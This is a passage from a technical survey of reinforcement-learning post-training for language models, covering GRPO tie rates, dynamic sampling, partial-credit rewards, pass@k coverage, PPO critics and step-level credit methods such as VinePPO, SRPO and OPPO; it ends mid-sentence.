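These results are compatible because they make different assumptions. In a sum, changing one step changes the score whatever the other steps were, so a learner can separate the contributions by comparing many rollouts. In the lock, changing one digit affects the score only if all the others are right. The two-step problems use a sum but lack good coverage. Chen and colleagues also prove that about $C_{\text{cov}} H^3/\varepsilon^2$ rollouts suffice in general, where $C_{\text{cov}}$ measures how well a single collection of data could cover all the policies under consideration. $C_{\text{cov}}$ must be exponentially large in the two-step problems, or the two theorems would contradict each other.

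### What changes with a pretrained model

The advantage that Jia and colleagues gain from step-level coverage disappears for a language model. The state is the whole prefix, so the last state and action form the entire completion, and covering every state and action means covering every completion. The assumption that rewards are summed also holds trivially, because any final score is a sum of zeros and one last reward.

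Coverage can still be good if the model already solves the problem some of the time. If the pass rate is $p$, a new policy that produces only the current model's correct answers, in their current proportions, makes each one exactly $1/p$ times as likely. At a pass rate of 10%, the coverage coefficient is 10, regardless of answer length.

A verifier for a long calculation often gives no partial credit for correct steps, since one uncorrected error can ruin the result. Pretraining makes this manageable by making each step reliable. A solution with 20 essential steps succeeds about once in a million attempts if each step has a 50% chance of being right, and 36% of the time if each has a 95% chance. But the problem returns on longer tasks, since with 200 steps at 95% each, only about one attempt in 28,000 succeeds.

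*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves a version of this for a simplified, linear language model. If the original model gives the correct response a probability of $\alpha$, a form of policy gradient can raise that probability to $1 - \varepsilon$ using a number of scored responses that grows roughly as $1/\alpha + 1/\varepsilon$. If the correct response is not already reasonably likely under the original model, the number needed may grow exponentially with the response's length, but rewards for individual steps can avoid that growth.

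The upper bounds of Jia and colleagues, Ren and Xie, and Chen and colleagues are for algorithms that fit explicit models of the step rewards and reuse every recorded rollout. They don't apply to GRPO, which fits no such model and usually discards its rollouts after a few updates. Jia and colleagues suggest that any observed gap between training on final scores and training on step rewards probably reflects the limits of current algorithms. That is plausible where rewards are additive and coverage is good, but the lock example shows that it can't be true of every task.

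## What happens when every sampled answer gets the same score?

Almost every attempt at the combination lock scores 0, and GRPO learns nothing from a group of identical scores. Whether all the answers fail or all succeed, each score equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero. (Programs add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.)

If the objective includes a KL penalty, the penalty still affects the model when every sampled answer gets the same score. Once the model has learned to solve a problem every time, that problem produces only small updates towards the reference model, which solved it less often.

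### The probability of a tie

Suppose the model solves a problem with pass rate $p$ and writes $G$ answers independently. All of them are correct with probability $p^G$ and all are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$, so

$$P(\text{all scores equal}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

| Pass rate | $G$ = 8 | $G$ = 16 | $G$ = 64 | $G$ = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% | about 0 |
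| 0.01 or 0.99 | 92% | 85% | 53% | 0.6% |
| 0.001 or 0.999 | 99.2% | 98.4% | 94% | 60% |

At a pass rate of 1%, only one in 13 groups of eight answers has mixed scores, so the model writes about 103 answers for each group it can learn from. If each answer has 5,000 tokens, that is over half a million tokens, of which the update uses 40,000. At a pass rate of 0.1%, getting a mixed group takes about 1,000 answers whether the groups hold 8 or 64, because only about one answer in a thousand is correct.

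The formula applies to one prompt at a time, so putting an average pass rate into it can be badly misleading. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to rewrite questions as search queries. The simplest reward was 1 if a passage containing the answer appeared among the top search results and 0 otherwise. A prompted rewriter without this training succeeded on 80.6% of questions at a cutoff of ten results. If every question had that pass rate, all eight rewrites would get the same score in about 18% of groups of eight. The actual figure was 93.5%, because rewrites of most questions nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed. Every rewrite failed in 18.3% of groups, which leaves about three quarters in which every rewrite succeeded. Most of the wasted groups therefore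 came from easy prompts, although the paper's argument is about hard ones.

*DAPO* shows that the share of prompts whose sampled answers all get perfect scores rises steadily during training. Each batch therefore contains fewer groups with differing scores, and its gradient gets noisier.

Ties waste computation, but they don't bias the gradient as long as the trainer counts tied groups as zeros and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. For a problem the model almost never solves, the true gradient is tiny anyway. A fixed baseline would produce an update even when every answer failed, but most of the probability taken from those answers would go to other wrong answers, as in Samineni and colleagues' training on wrong answers alone.

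### Spending samples where scores differ

DAPO addresses this problem with dynamic sampling, which keeps drawing new prompts until the batch is full of prompts whose answers have mixed scores. In its experiments, a batch held 512 prompts with 16 answers each. Dynamic sampling added eight points on AIME 2024, the largest single gain in the recipe, but it was the last step added, and the gains might have been divided differently in another order. The model wrote more answers per update but needed fewer updates, so total training time hardly changed. In a system that waits for every answer before updating, a few very long answers cause most of the delay anyway.

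Tied groups contribute only zeros, so discarding them does not change the relative influence of the other prompts. The effect is that of a larger batch with the tied groups removed. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises dynamic sampling for favouring problems of medium difficulty, because with a fixed group size the trainer will almost certainly discard the hard ones. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to plain GRPO. *Reinforce-Ada* instead adapts the number of samples to the prompt, so that a hard problem can get more attempts.

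Dynamic sampling doesn't always help. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that, with groups of eight answers, it raised the training objective and the computation required but not the accuracy. The paper suggests that the filter may remove a prompt's correct answers and leave only inferior ones to compare. DAPO's rule keeps or drops whole groups, so either that explanation is wrong or the experiment tested a different procedure.

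A trainer can also choose prompts by difficulty before generating any training answers. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, sample each problem up to 256 times with each of three random seeds and record when the first correct answer appears. They then choose a range of difficulties that favours hard problems but includes enough solvable ones to produce groups with both correct and incorrect answers. Pass rates change as the model learns, so they repeat the measurement in each of three rounds. Classifying one problem as out of reach takes 768 attempts, enough to fill 96 training groups of eight.

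One way to keep hard problems in training is to sample more answers per prompt. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after 3,000 training steps and increased the number of answers per prompt from 16 to 512. Its accuracy in mathematics started rising again, whereas further training with 16 answers eventually lowered it. The researchers report that the share of prompts passing the dynamic-sampling filter rose from 41% to 62%. Generation also sped up from 36.5 to 72.4 answers per second on 64 processors, because larger groups used the hardware more efficiently.

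Even so, 38% of prompts failed the filter. All 512 answers are more likely than not to get the same score only if the pass rate is below about 0.14% or above 99.86%. The model therefore probably almost never or almost always solved most of the rejected prompts, and the extra 496 answers were a poor use of compute on the easy ones.

### Partial credit

Dynamic sampling and larger groups still depend on the model finding a complete solution by itself. With partial credit, two failed answers can get different scores. Bansal and colleagues compared several rewards in their search task, using the same model and groups of eight rewrites. One graded reward depended on how many of the returned passages contained the answer and how high those passages ranked, with deductions for dropping the question's key words or writing a malformed query. Another combined this reward with a score from a second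 language model, which graded each rewrite against a rubric of weighted criteria. The criteria came from experts' gradings of about 100 examples.

| Rewriting method | Groups with mixed scores | Answer in top 3 | Answer in top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, original question | – | 71.9% | 83.3% |
| Prompting only | – | 67.9% | 80.6% |
| Trained on 0 or 1 | 6.5% | 68.0% | 80.8% |
| Trained on graded search results | 41.4% | 71.9% | 82.0% |
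| Trained on graded results and rubric | 44.6% | 74.0% | 83.9% |

The run with a 0-or-1 reward barely differs from prompting, but Bansal and colleagues designed it as a control that would stall. They resampled tied groups in the graded-reward runs but not in the binary one, because resampling would have hidden the stalled gradient they wanted to expose. The comparison therefore shows what can happen when tied groups aren't resampled, but not how much better a graded reward is than a binary reward with dynamic sampling.

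The last two rows make a cleaner comparison, because both runs used resampling and had similar shares of mixed groups. Only the run with the rubric beat the original question. The run rewarded on graded search results had plenty of score differences to learn from, but its rewritten queries did only about as well as the original question. Partial credit also left more than half of the groups tied, although by the paper's theoretical argument a graded reward should almost always separate the answers.

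Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, varied both the reward and the starting probability. In one task, the model had to produce a particular film quotation. When only the full quotation earned a reward, Qwen2-7B went from 3.5% to 99.9%, while Qwen3-1.7B went from 0.5% to 10%. Rewarding outputs for being a few edits away from the quotation brought the smaller model to nearly 50%. Models that Clay and colleagues had first trained to avoid the quotation stayed at zero with the all-or-nothing reward.

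The second task was a single AIME problem, which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 3.9% of the time. Training on the final answer alone raised this rate to 10.2%. When a language-model judge also gave credit for up to five intermediate results, the rate rose to 92.2%. A version of the model trained to avoid the correct answer never gave that answer under either reward, even though it learned many of the intermediate results from partial credit.

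Clay and colleagues conclude that a good enough partial reward can teach behaviour that the starting model has almost no chance of producing. The AIME result doesn't establish this, and the model that did start near zero only partly succeeded. On AIME, a starting pass rate of 3.9% would give mixed scores in about 27% of groups of eight, and Qwen2-7B mastered the quotation from a similar starting point without partial credit, so ties alone don't explain why the final-answer run stalled. The AIME model was also trained and tested on the same problem, so it may have learned how to reach one answer rather than a general method.

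### Hints and partial solutions

A trainer who has a worked solution can give the model part of it. In the earlier example of 20 essential steps, each with a 50% chance of being right, the model almost never succeeds from the bare prompt. If the prompt includes the first 17 steps, it succeeds one time in eight, and about 66% of groups of eight have mixed scores. When the model can reliably finish from there, the trainer removes a few more steps, and so on back to the beginning. Cai and colleagues refer to this as reverse curriculum learning. (Restarting from the middle of the model's own attempt needs no known solution and serves mainly to work out which steps deserved credit.)

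The method needs a solution for every problem. The model also practises from openings that it might never write itself, so it may still fail without a hint even if it succeeds with one. If a hint gives away too much, all the answers are correct and the scores tie again.

Cai and colleagues instead provide hints as worked solutions. In each round, they pick ten problems that the model solves only after dozens of attempts and ten that are just too hard for it to solve in 256. A stronger model writes solutions to these 20 problems, and the original model learns to imitate them in a short stage of supervised training. They then run ordinary GRPO on problems in the chosen range of difficulty. The worked solutions are meant to raise the pass rate on similar problems far enough above zero for the model to learn from rewards.

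### Can a reward teach what the model almost never does?

If a correct answer never appears in training, no score can reinforce it. Researchers have long disputed whether final-answer training adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable, and most of the evidence uses pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, averaged over a set of problems. For a single problem with pass rate $p$, that chance is $1-(1-p)^k$.

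Training can raise a model's accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1) while lowering its chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts. Suppose a model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and zero. Averaged over the two problems, pass@1 rises from 10.5% to 45%, but pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is correct, falls from 96% to 50%.

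*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with their base models (the models before this training) in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them with many. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Results were similar across six training algorithms, including GRPO and PPO.

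A model with hundreds of attempts may guess the right number. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing is also unlikely to explain correct answers in programming, where the code has to pass a set of tests. Their evidence that the trained model's solutions were already likely under the base model is weaker, since it comes from two AIME problems.

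The tie formula suggests one reason for the loss. Problems with a pass rate of about 0.5% matter a lot for pass@256, but 96% of their groups of eight tie. These problems therefore produce almost no updates of their own, while updates from other problems change the same parameters. Raising the group size from 8 to 32 still leaves 85% of groups tied. When Yue and colleagues tried this, coverage improved slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one. They left open whether much longer or larger training would change the outcome.

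NVIDIA's ProRL project replied that Yue and colleagues had looked at fields in which base models were already well trained, and that long training could extend a model's range in other fields. The project trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which BroRL later continued to train, for thousands of steps on mathematics, code, science and puzzles. It used dynamic sampling and a KL penalty whose reference model it periodically replaced.

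In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom had also worked on ProRL, tested ProRL's models with 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per question. The second version solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics, but failed to solve 175 that the starting model had solved. Some apparent discoveries were large gains in reliability. On a hard graph-colouring task, accuracy on one attempt rose from 12% to 96%, but both models solved every question within 2,048 attempts. On a few other puzzles, the trained model still solved more questions than the starting model at the largest number of attempts tested.

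The trained model lost 175 questions that the starting model had solved and gained 48 that it had not. If chance alone decided which model found a rare solution, gains and losses would be about equally common, so these counts indicate a real net loss. But they exaggerate the imbalance, because the starting model had already solved 2,563 of the 3,404 questions, leaving only 841 to gain. The trained model lost 6.8% of the 2,563 and gained 5.7% of the 841.

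Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that coverage sometimes rose and sometimes fell. They trained Qwen3-14B on 48,000 mathematics problems and sampled up to 1,024 answers per question. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Coverage fell from 27 to 25 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 and rose from 23 to 25 on AIME 2025. The AIME results are weak evidence either way, because each change amounts to two problems, and three of those four problems depend on one to three correct answers in 1,024.

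Individual programming problems gave clearer results. After training on mathematics and code together, the model failed all 1,024 attempts at a problem that the base model had solved 375 times, because every program it wrote was too slow. On another problem, successes rose from 0 to 74. Both changes are far too large to be sampling accidents. But zero successes in 1,024 attempts doesn't show that a model lacked the ability, only that its pass rate was below about 0.29%, with 95% confidence.

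The same difficulty affects claims about new strategies. Cheng and colleagues used a language model to classify solution methods and found that 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method missing from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. But a method that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time. Their theory attributes wider coverage to a shift in preference among existing strategies and doesn't require new ones.

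In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), training apparently taught the model to solve 29 school mathematics problems, but the base model could already solve all of them within 64 attempts. Its average pass rate on them was 23.5%, a range where GRPO works well, so this result has little bearing on problems the base model rarely solves.

Softmax gives every token some probability, so no finite number of samples can prove that an answer was impossible before training. The practical question is whether training can make a very rare success common. The BoxNet results suggest that training on final scores can help when successes are rare but not absent. The lost programming problem shows that it can also destroy an ability the model used regularly.

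Text from outside the model has widened coverage more consistently. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions outperformed its base model at every number of attempts. When Wu and colleagues compared two ways of training the same base model on the same dataset, supervised training maintained or widened coverage on all six benchmarks, while DAPO narrowed it on four. Cai and colleagues selected problems by difficulty and added teacher solutions, which raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points across five base models, whereas plain training lowered it by 0.5. Their main comparison doesn't separate the effect of the solutions from that of the problem selection, so it can't show that better selection alone would have been enough.

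## Can finer credit be worked out from the final score alone?

When answers in a group get different scores, the scores show which answers were better but not which steps made them better. To divide the credit within an answer, a trainer needs prefix values, which are averages of final scores. Finer credit can therefore be worked out without anyone judging individual steps, but only with good estimates of these averages at many points in every answer.

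### Credit as a change in value

Since appending a token has only one possible result, a token's advantage is simply the change in prefix value that it causes. Let $s_1$ be the prompt and $s_{T+1}$ the finished completion, whose value is its actual score $R$. When we add up the changes, all the intermediate values cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\right) = R - V(s_1)$$

Suppose a correct answer has four steps, and the prefix values are 0.3, 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0. The first step restates the problem, which doesn't change the chance of success. In the second, the model finds the right substitution, which triples that chance. The third is algebra that the model always gets right, and the fourth is a final calculation that it gets wrong one time in ten. The credits for the steps are 0, 0.6, 0 and 0.1, which add up to 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. GRPO with an exact baseline, and without its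 two divisions, gives every token in all four steps the full 0.7.

That 0.7 is the sum of a step's own change in value, the changes before it and the changes after it. For the fourth step, 0.6 comes from earlier changes and 0.1 from its own. The earlier and later changes don't affect the expected gradient, but in a single rollout they add the noise that finer credit should remove. Exact credit can also reward part of a failed answer. If the final calculation had been wrong, the credits would have been 0, +0.6, 0 and −0.9, and training would still have reinforced the substitution.

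A change in value has a causal meaning because it compares what the model wrote with what it would have written on average from the same prefix. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit-assignment methods, distinguishes between estimates made by rerunning the model from a restored state and estimates that only predict the outcome. It treats predictions as proxies unless they are calibrated against such reruns.

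### PPO's critic

PPO estimates prefix values with its critic, a copy of a language model whose output layer produces one number. Training minimises the squared difference between that number and the final score at every prefix of every rollout. The prefix value is the best possible prediction under this objective. But almost every long prefix appears only once in training, with one score, so the critic has to generalise from similar texts.

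PPO turns the predictions into advantages with generalised advantage estimation (GAE). Without discounting, and with the final score as the last value, the formula is

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t} \lambda^k \left(\hat{V}(s_{t+k+1}) - \hat{V}(s_{t+k})\right)$$

At $\lambda = 0$, each token gets only the next change in predicted value. At $\lambda = 1$, the sum telescopes to $R - \hat{V}(s_t)$, the actual score minus the prediction. The table applies the formula to the four-step answer, treating each step as one token and assuming a perfect critic.

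| Step | Value before | Value after | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 | GRPO, exact baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Every column gives the right gradient on average when the critic is perfect, but only $\lambda = 1$ does when the critic is imperfect, because at that setting the critic's prediction serves only as a baseline.

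PPO implementations often use $\lambda = 0.95$, which works poorly for long answers. The actual score enters the formula only through the last difference, so its direct weight on a token 100 places earlier is $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%. At 1,000 places the weight is about $5 \times 10^{-23}$. The training signal for early tokens comes almost entirely from how the critic's predictions change over the next few dozen tokens. If those predictions are wrong, the verifier's score can't correct them directly.

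*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan et al., 2025) traced PPO's failures on long reasoning to this dependence and to a badly initialised critic. Its variant, value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), first trains the critic on rollouts from the unchanged starting policy. It then uses $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's training targets, so that the final score reaches every prefix at full strength. For the policy, it uses a lower $\lambda$.

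*VAPO* (2025), also from ByteDance, keeps both changes and makes the policy's $\lambda$ depend on the answer's length $l$, as $1 - 1/(0.05\,l)$, which gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. This spreads information further, but the first token of a long answer still gets a direct weight of only about $e^{-20}$, or two billionths, so VAPO relies just as heavily on the critic.

VAPO reached about 60% on AIME 2024, compared with 50% for DAPO, using the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Accuracy fell to 11% without the critic's initial training and to 33% without the separate values of $\lambda$. These results show that a critic can work on long answers and that its preparation matters a great deal. They don't show that the critic accounts for the ten-point lead, because VAPO makes other additions too, such as training the model to imitate its own correct answers. VAPO also trains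 a critic, so the two methods use different amounts of compute for the same number of updates.

### Does a critic recognise a good step?

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) tested how well the critic in ordinary PPO estimates the value of intermediate steps. They trained DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH and measured each step's value by sampling 256 continuations from it. The critic's predictions were off by 0.11 on average, and GRPO's group average was off by 0.15.

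They then sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the critic gave its highest prediction to the best one. For most of training, it did little better than chance, which is 20%. Yet its explained variance, the usual measure of a critic's quality, was between 0.7 and 0.9, which made it look well trained. A critic can probably score well on that measure by separating easy problems from hard ones and promising answers from ones that have already gone wrong. Credit assignment depends on the much smaller differences between possible next steps.

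The critic's errors also grew towards the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble those in the training data, while later steps vary more, so the critic has fewer similar examples to learn from.

### Sampling continuations

VinePPO replaces the critic's predictions with measurements. For every answer used in training, the procedure is as follows:

1. Split the answer into reasoning steps.
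2. Feed the text up to each step boundary back into the current policy and sample $K$ continuations, nine by default.
3. Score the continuations with the verifier and take their average as the value of that prefix.
4. Give all tokens in a step the change in value across it, then apply PPO's usual update to the original answer.

The extra continuations serve only to estimate values, and the policy doesn't train on them. The gradient estimate is unbiased for any $K$, and a larger $K$ makes it less noisy.

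In one example, the model had to find $a/b$ given that $(2-7i)(a+bi)$ is purely imaginary. The estimated chance of success was 0.4 at the start and did not change after the model wrote that it would expand the product. It rose to 1.0 after the model wrote the correct expansion and stayed at 1.0 from then on, so one step out of five received all the credit. In a larger sample of solutions, most steps had little or no effect on the chance of success.

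| Training | RhoMath 1.1B, GSM8K | RhoMath 1.1B, MATH | DeepSeekMath 7B, GSM8K | DeepSeekMath 7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised start | 40.3% | 15.5% | 69.6% | 32.8% |
| GRPO | 44.6% | 17.8% | 74.8% | 36.4% |
| PPO | 50.1% | 18.1% | 78.9% | 42.8% |
| VinePPO | 53.4% | 23.0% | 80.1% | 46.0% |

PPO and VinePPO differ only in how they estimate values, so comparing them isolates the effect of better credit more cleanly than most comparisons do. On MATH with the smaller model, VinePPO's accuracy rose with the number of continuations, from 19.9% with one to 21.2% with three and 23.0% with nine. PPO beat GRPO in all four columns, although PPO's critic could barely rank next steps. A rough value for each prefix was apparently better than one value for the whole answer. However, Kazemnejad and colleagues searched PPO's settings extensively, then started GRPO from those settings with some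 further tuning, which may have favoured PPO.

Every method trained on 64 answers per question, not counting VinePPO's extra continuations. An answer with ten steps has nine interior boundaries, and nine continuations from each make 81. These are on average about half as long as the full answer, so together they contain as much text as about 40 additional answers. A fair test would also give GRPO those 40 answers.

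The earlier example of 1,000 choices, of which only the first matters, shows why this could change the result. If the answer is divided into ten steps of 100 choices, the outcome is settled after the first step. Even one continuation from each boundary then measures the remaining values exactly, and only the first 100 choices get credit. The number of rollouts needed for the signal to match the noise falls from 999 to 99. With one continuation per boundary, each rollout requires 5.5 times as many generated tokens, so the total number of tokens still falls by almost half. With nine per boundary, each rollout requires 41.5 times as many, and sampling more answers without continuations would take fewer tokens.

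The number of generated tokens is only a partial measure of compute, though, because software can generate many continuations in parallel and the policy doesn't train on them. On the same hardware, a VinePPO update took up to twice as long as a PPO update with the 7B model and up to five times as long with the 1.1B model. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy on MATH 1.51 and 3.0 times as fast, respectively. This compares the methods at matched compute, but only against PPO and on short solutions.

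Estimating values by sampling is harder for long solutions. In *RREDCoT*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) needed 100 GPU-hours to do this for just 30 AIME problems, with up to 40 segments per solution. Cutting the continuations short saves time but discards many that would have reached the correct answer, which makes the estimates too low.

Of the methods here, VinePPO comes closest to measuring a causal contribution, because it reruns the policy from the actual prefix and uses the actual verifier. But Zhang notes that feeding text back into a model doesn't restore its exact internal state from the original generation, and small numerical differences can change what follows. Repeating nominally identical reruns would show how much of the measured credit comes from these differences.

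### Restarting at a suspected error

Sampling at every boundary uses most of its compute on steps that don't matter. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) introduces self-reset policy optimization (SRPO), which samples from one place instead. SRPO asks the model to identify the first wrong step in its own failed answer. The model then writes four new continuations from just before that step. The trainer compares their scores as GRPO would and assigns credit only to the new text. The rest of the batch is four ordinary answers written from the prompt alone.

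Samanta and colleagues support the idea with a theorem about an idealised algorithm. Let $p$ be the share of visited prefixes from which some available step would improve the expected score by at least a fixed amount. An oracle that recognises those prefixes raises the guaranteed improvement per update by a factor of $1/p$ and reduces the number of samples needed for the guarantee by a factor of $1/p^2$. If one prefix in ten qualifies, the guaranteed improvement is ten times larger and requires 100 times fewer samples. The theorem covers only a single update and assumes a perfect oracle.

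In programming tasks, about half of the trained model's restarts came too late, leaving the first error, as located by Claude Opus 4.5, in the prefix. At least one of the four continuations was correct in 28.7% of groups that restarted early enough and in 16.3% of those that restarted too late. Early restarts also leave more of the solution to rewrite, which may explain part of the difference.

The choice of restart location seemed to matter, since a version that restarted at random steps performed about as well as GRPO. On programming problems, SRPO reached the same pass rates two to three times faster than either. The evaluation used the training problems with held-out tests, so this result concerns learning speed more than generalisation.

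The reasoning results are harder to interpret. Samanta and colleagues trained on 400 olympiad problems and evaluated on ten benchmarks. SRPO had the best score on seven of them with Qwen2.5-14B and on six with OLMo-3-7B. On olympiad problems, the kind it trained on, the Qwen model scored 25.5% after SRPO, 25.0% after GRPO and 26.0% before any training. The large gains were on other kinds of questions, such as physics, where SRPO scored 45.5% and GRPO 26.9%. Better handling of the answer format might explain this pattern just as well as better reasoning.

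The comparison roughly matched compute, at eight rollouts per prompt. That count excludes the failed answer and the search for its error, but the restarted continuations are shorter than full answers. Continuations in a restarted group share the same prefix, so differences in their scores come from what follows it. However, the location of the error is only the model's guess, and all tokens within a continuation still receive the same credit.

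### Comparing and scoring segments

Segment policy optimization (SPO), introduced by Guo and colleagues in 2025, lies between VinePPO and GRPO. It divides an answer into a modest number of segments and estimates the value at each boundary from continuations that share the same prefix. One version places the boundaries where the policy was unsure of the next token, so that each segment contains some real choices. Another, SPO-Tree, arranges the samples as a tree and estimates each branch's value as the average score of its descendants.

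Like VinePPO, SPO measures effects through actual reruns, but more coarsely and with less compute. Guo and colleagues reported gains of 6 to 12 points over PPO and GRPO on GSM8K. In Samanta and colleagues' roughly compute-matched comparison, SPO-Tree barely differed from GRPO with the Qwen model, scoring 25.1% against 25.0% on olympiad problems and 71.7% against 69.5% on StrategyQA, which tests multi-step everyday reasoning. The second study shows that the gains don't appear everywhere, but it doesn't refute the first, because the two used different models, data and versions of SPO.

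Shapley values, from game theory, credit each segment with the average difference it makes to the score when added to every possible selection of the others. Calculating them exactly for $n$ segments requires scoring $2^n$ selections, about a million for 20 segments, so SCAR, a method built on this idea, uses sampled approximations, according to Zhang. The credits add up to the total reward. However, the policy would rarely write an answer with pieces missing, so Shapley values measure something different from a change in prefix value.

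For tasks without a verifier, *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin et al., 2025) trains a reward model that scores each segment of an answer. The model learns from people's choices between whole answers, which it predicts by combining its segment scores into one score per answer. Each choice therefore constrains only the combined scores. If an answer has two segments, scores of 2 and 0 fit as well as 0 and 2. The data can favour one split only because similar segments recur in other answers, so the segment scores depend on how the network generalises. They are a proxy for each segment's contribution, and the method does no reruns to check them.

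### Redistribution from a known answer

Two recent methods avoid extra sampling by measuring the probability the model assigns to certain texts, which takes one pass through the network instead of token-by-token generation. Both require the correct answer in addition to the final score.

RREDCoT, the method of Ielanskyi and colleagues, divides the model's reasoning into segments. After each segment, it computes the probability that the model would give the reference answer if it had to answer immediately, and the probability that it would continue with a reference solution. A segment's share of the credit depends on how much it raises these probabilities.

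As in the binary-digits problem, the first quantity may not reflect a good choice of method until the model has carried it out. The second should help if the reference solution uses the same approach. If the model is using a different valid approach, its progress may make the reference solution less likely. Ielanskyi and colleagues expect such cases to be rare in mathematics, and their estimates correlated fairly well with values from sampled continuations, especially late in a solution.

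The RREDCoT paper also argues that redistribution leaves the best policy unchanged because the shares sum to 1. That condition isn't enough when the shares directly weight the tokens' gradients, as they do in RREDCoT. If the last token got all the credit, the shares would still sum to 1, but the model would never learn which first token to write. The shares must also match the changes in prefix value, up to a baseline, and RREDCoT only approximates those changes.

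After 500 updates with Qwen3-4B and answers of up to 25,000 tokens, RREDCoT scored 90.8% on AIME 2024 and GRPO scored 85.0%. RREDCoT led by 3.3 points on AIME 2026 and trailed by 1.7 on AIME 2025. However, the RREDCoT runs used 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the GRPO runs.

Oracle-prompted policy optimization (OPPO) treats each token as evidence about whether the answer will succeed. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *OPPO*, start from Bayes' theorem, which updates the odds of success, $V/(1-V)$, after each token:

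$$\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1 - V(s_{t+1})} = \frac{V(s_t)}{1 - V(s_t)} \times \frac{P(y_t \mid s_t, \text{success})}{P(y_t \mid s_t, \text{failure})}$$

If the value is 0.3 and a token is three times as likely in successful answers as in failed ones, the token raises the odds of success from 0.43 to 1.29 and the value to 0.56. At a value of 0.95, the same evidence adds only 0.03, so tokens get more credit when the outcome is still uncertain.

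Nobody can observe the two probabilities, so OPPO substitutes others. For success, it uses the token's probability when the prompt also contains the correct answer. For failure, it uses the token's ordinary probability, which mixes successes and failures. In the example, even if the first substitution were perfect, the second would reduce the ratio from 3 to 1.875 and the new value from 0.56 to 0.45. Multiplying the old value by 1.875 would have given the correct 0.56, but with imperfect estimates this simpler rule could produce values above 1.

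Li and colleagues report that the estimated values are well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of answers succeed when the estimate is 0.7. But calibration alone doesn't show that the credit is right. Assigning every prefix the prompt's overall pass rate would also be perfectly calibrated, even though it gives no step any credit.

OPPO takes only the size of each token's credit from its Bayesian estimate. Before a final normalisation, it makes the credit positive for every token in an answer that scored above its group's average and negative for every token in one that scored below. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 49.5% with this rule, 46.4% with GRPO and 43.0% when OPPO kept the estimate's original signs. Exact advantages would not need this correction, since some steps in failed answers deserve positive credit. OPPO works better as a way to weight uniform credit than as an estimate of each token's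 contribution.

Its main version adds one pass through the network per answer, so its compute is close to GRPO's. A version that uses a 32-billion-parameter model for scoring reached 51.3%, but it also brings in knowledge from a stronger model. Li and colleagues found larger gains on longer answers. For MATH answers above 1,024 tokens, the method scored 62.8% against GRPO's 52.0%, while answers below 257 tokens showed almost no difference. They grouped problems by the length of each model's own answers, so the longest group may contain different problems for the two models.

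### Weighting uncertain or influential tokens

The simplest methods keep the answer's single advantage and multiply it by a larger factor at selected tokens. One way to select them is by the entropy of the policy's choice at each position. It makes sense to ignore the most predictable tokens, because writing a token to which the policy gives a probability of 0.99 can change the value by at most 0.01. But high entropy doesn't imply a large effect, since the policy may split its probability between two synonyms.

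Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, select tokens by how much information passes through them on the way from the prompt to the answer. Their method, FlowTracer, uses the network's attention weights, which determine how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. Let $W_{ik}$ be the weight with which token $k$ draws on token $i$. Working backwards from the answer, the method computes how much of each token's influence reaches it, $h(i) = \sum_k W_{ik}\,h(k)$, and rescales the links:

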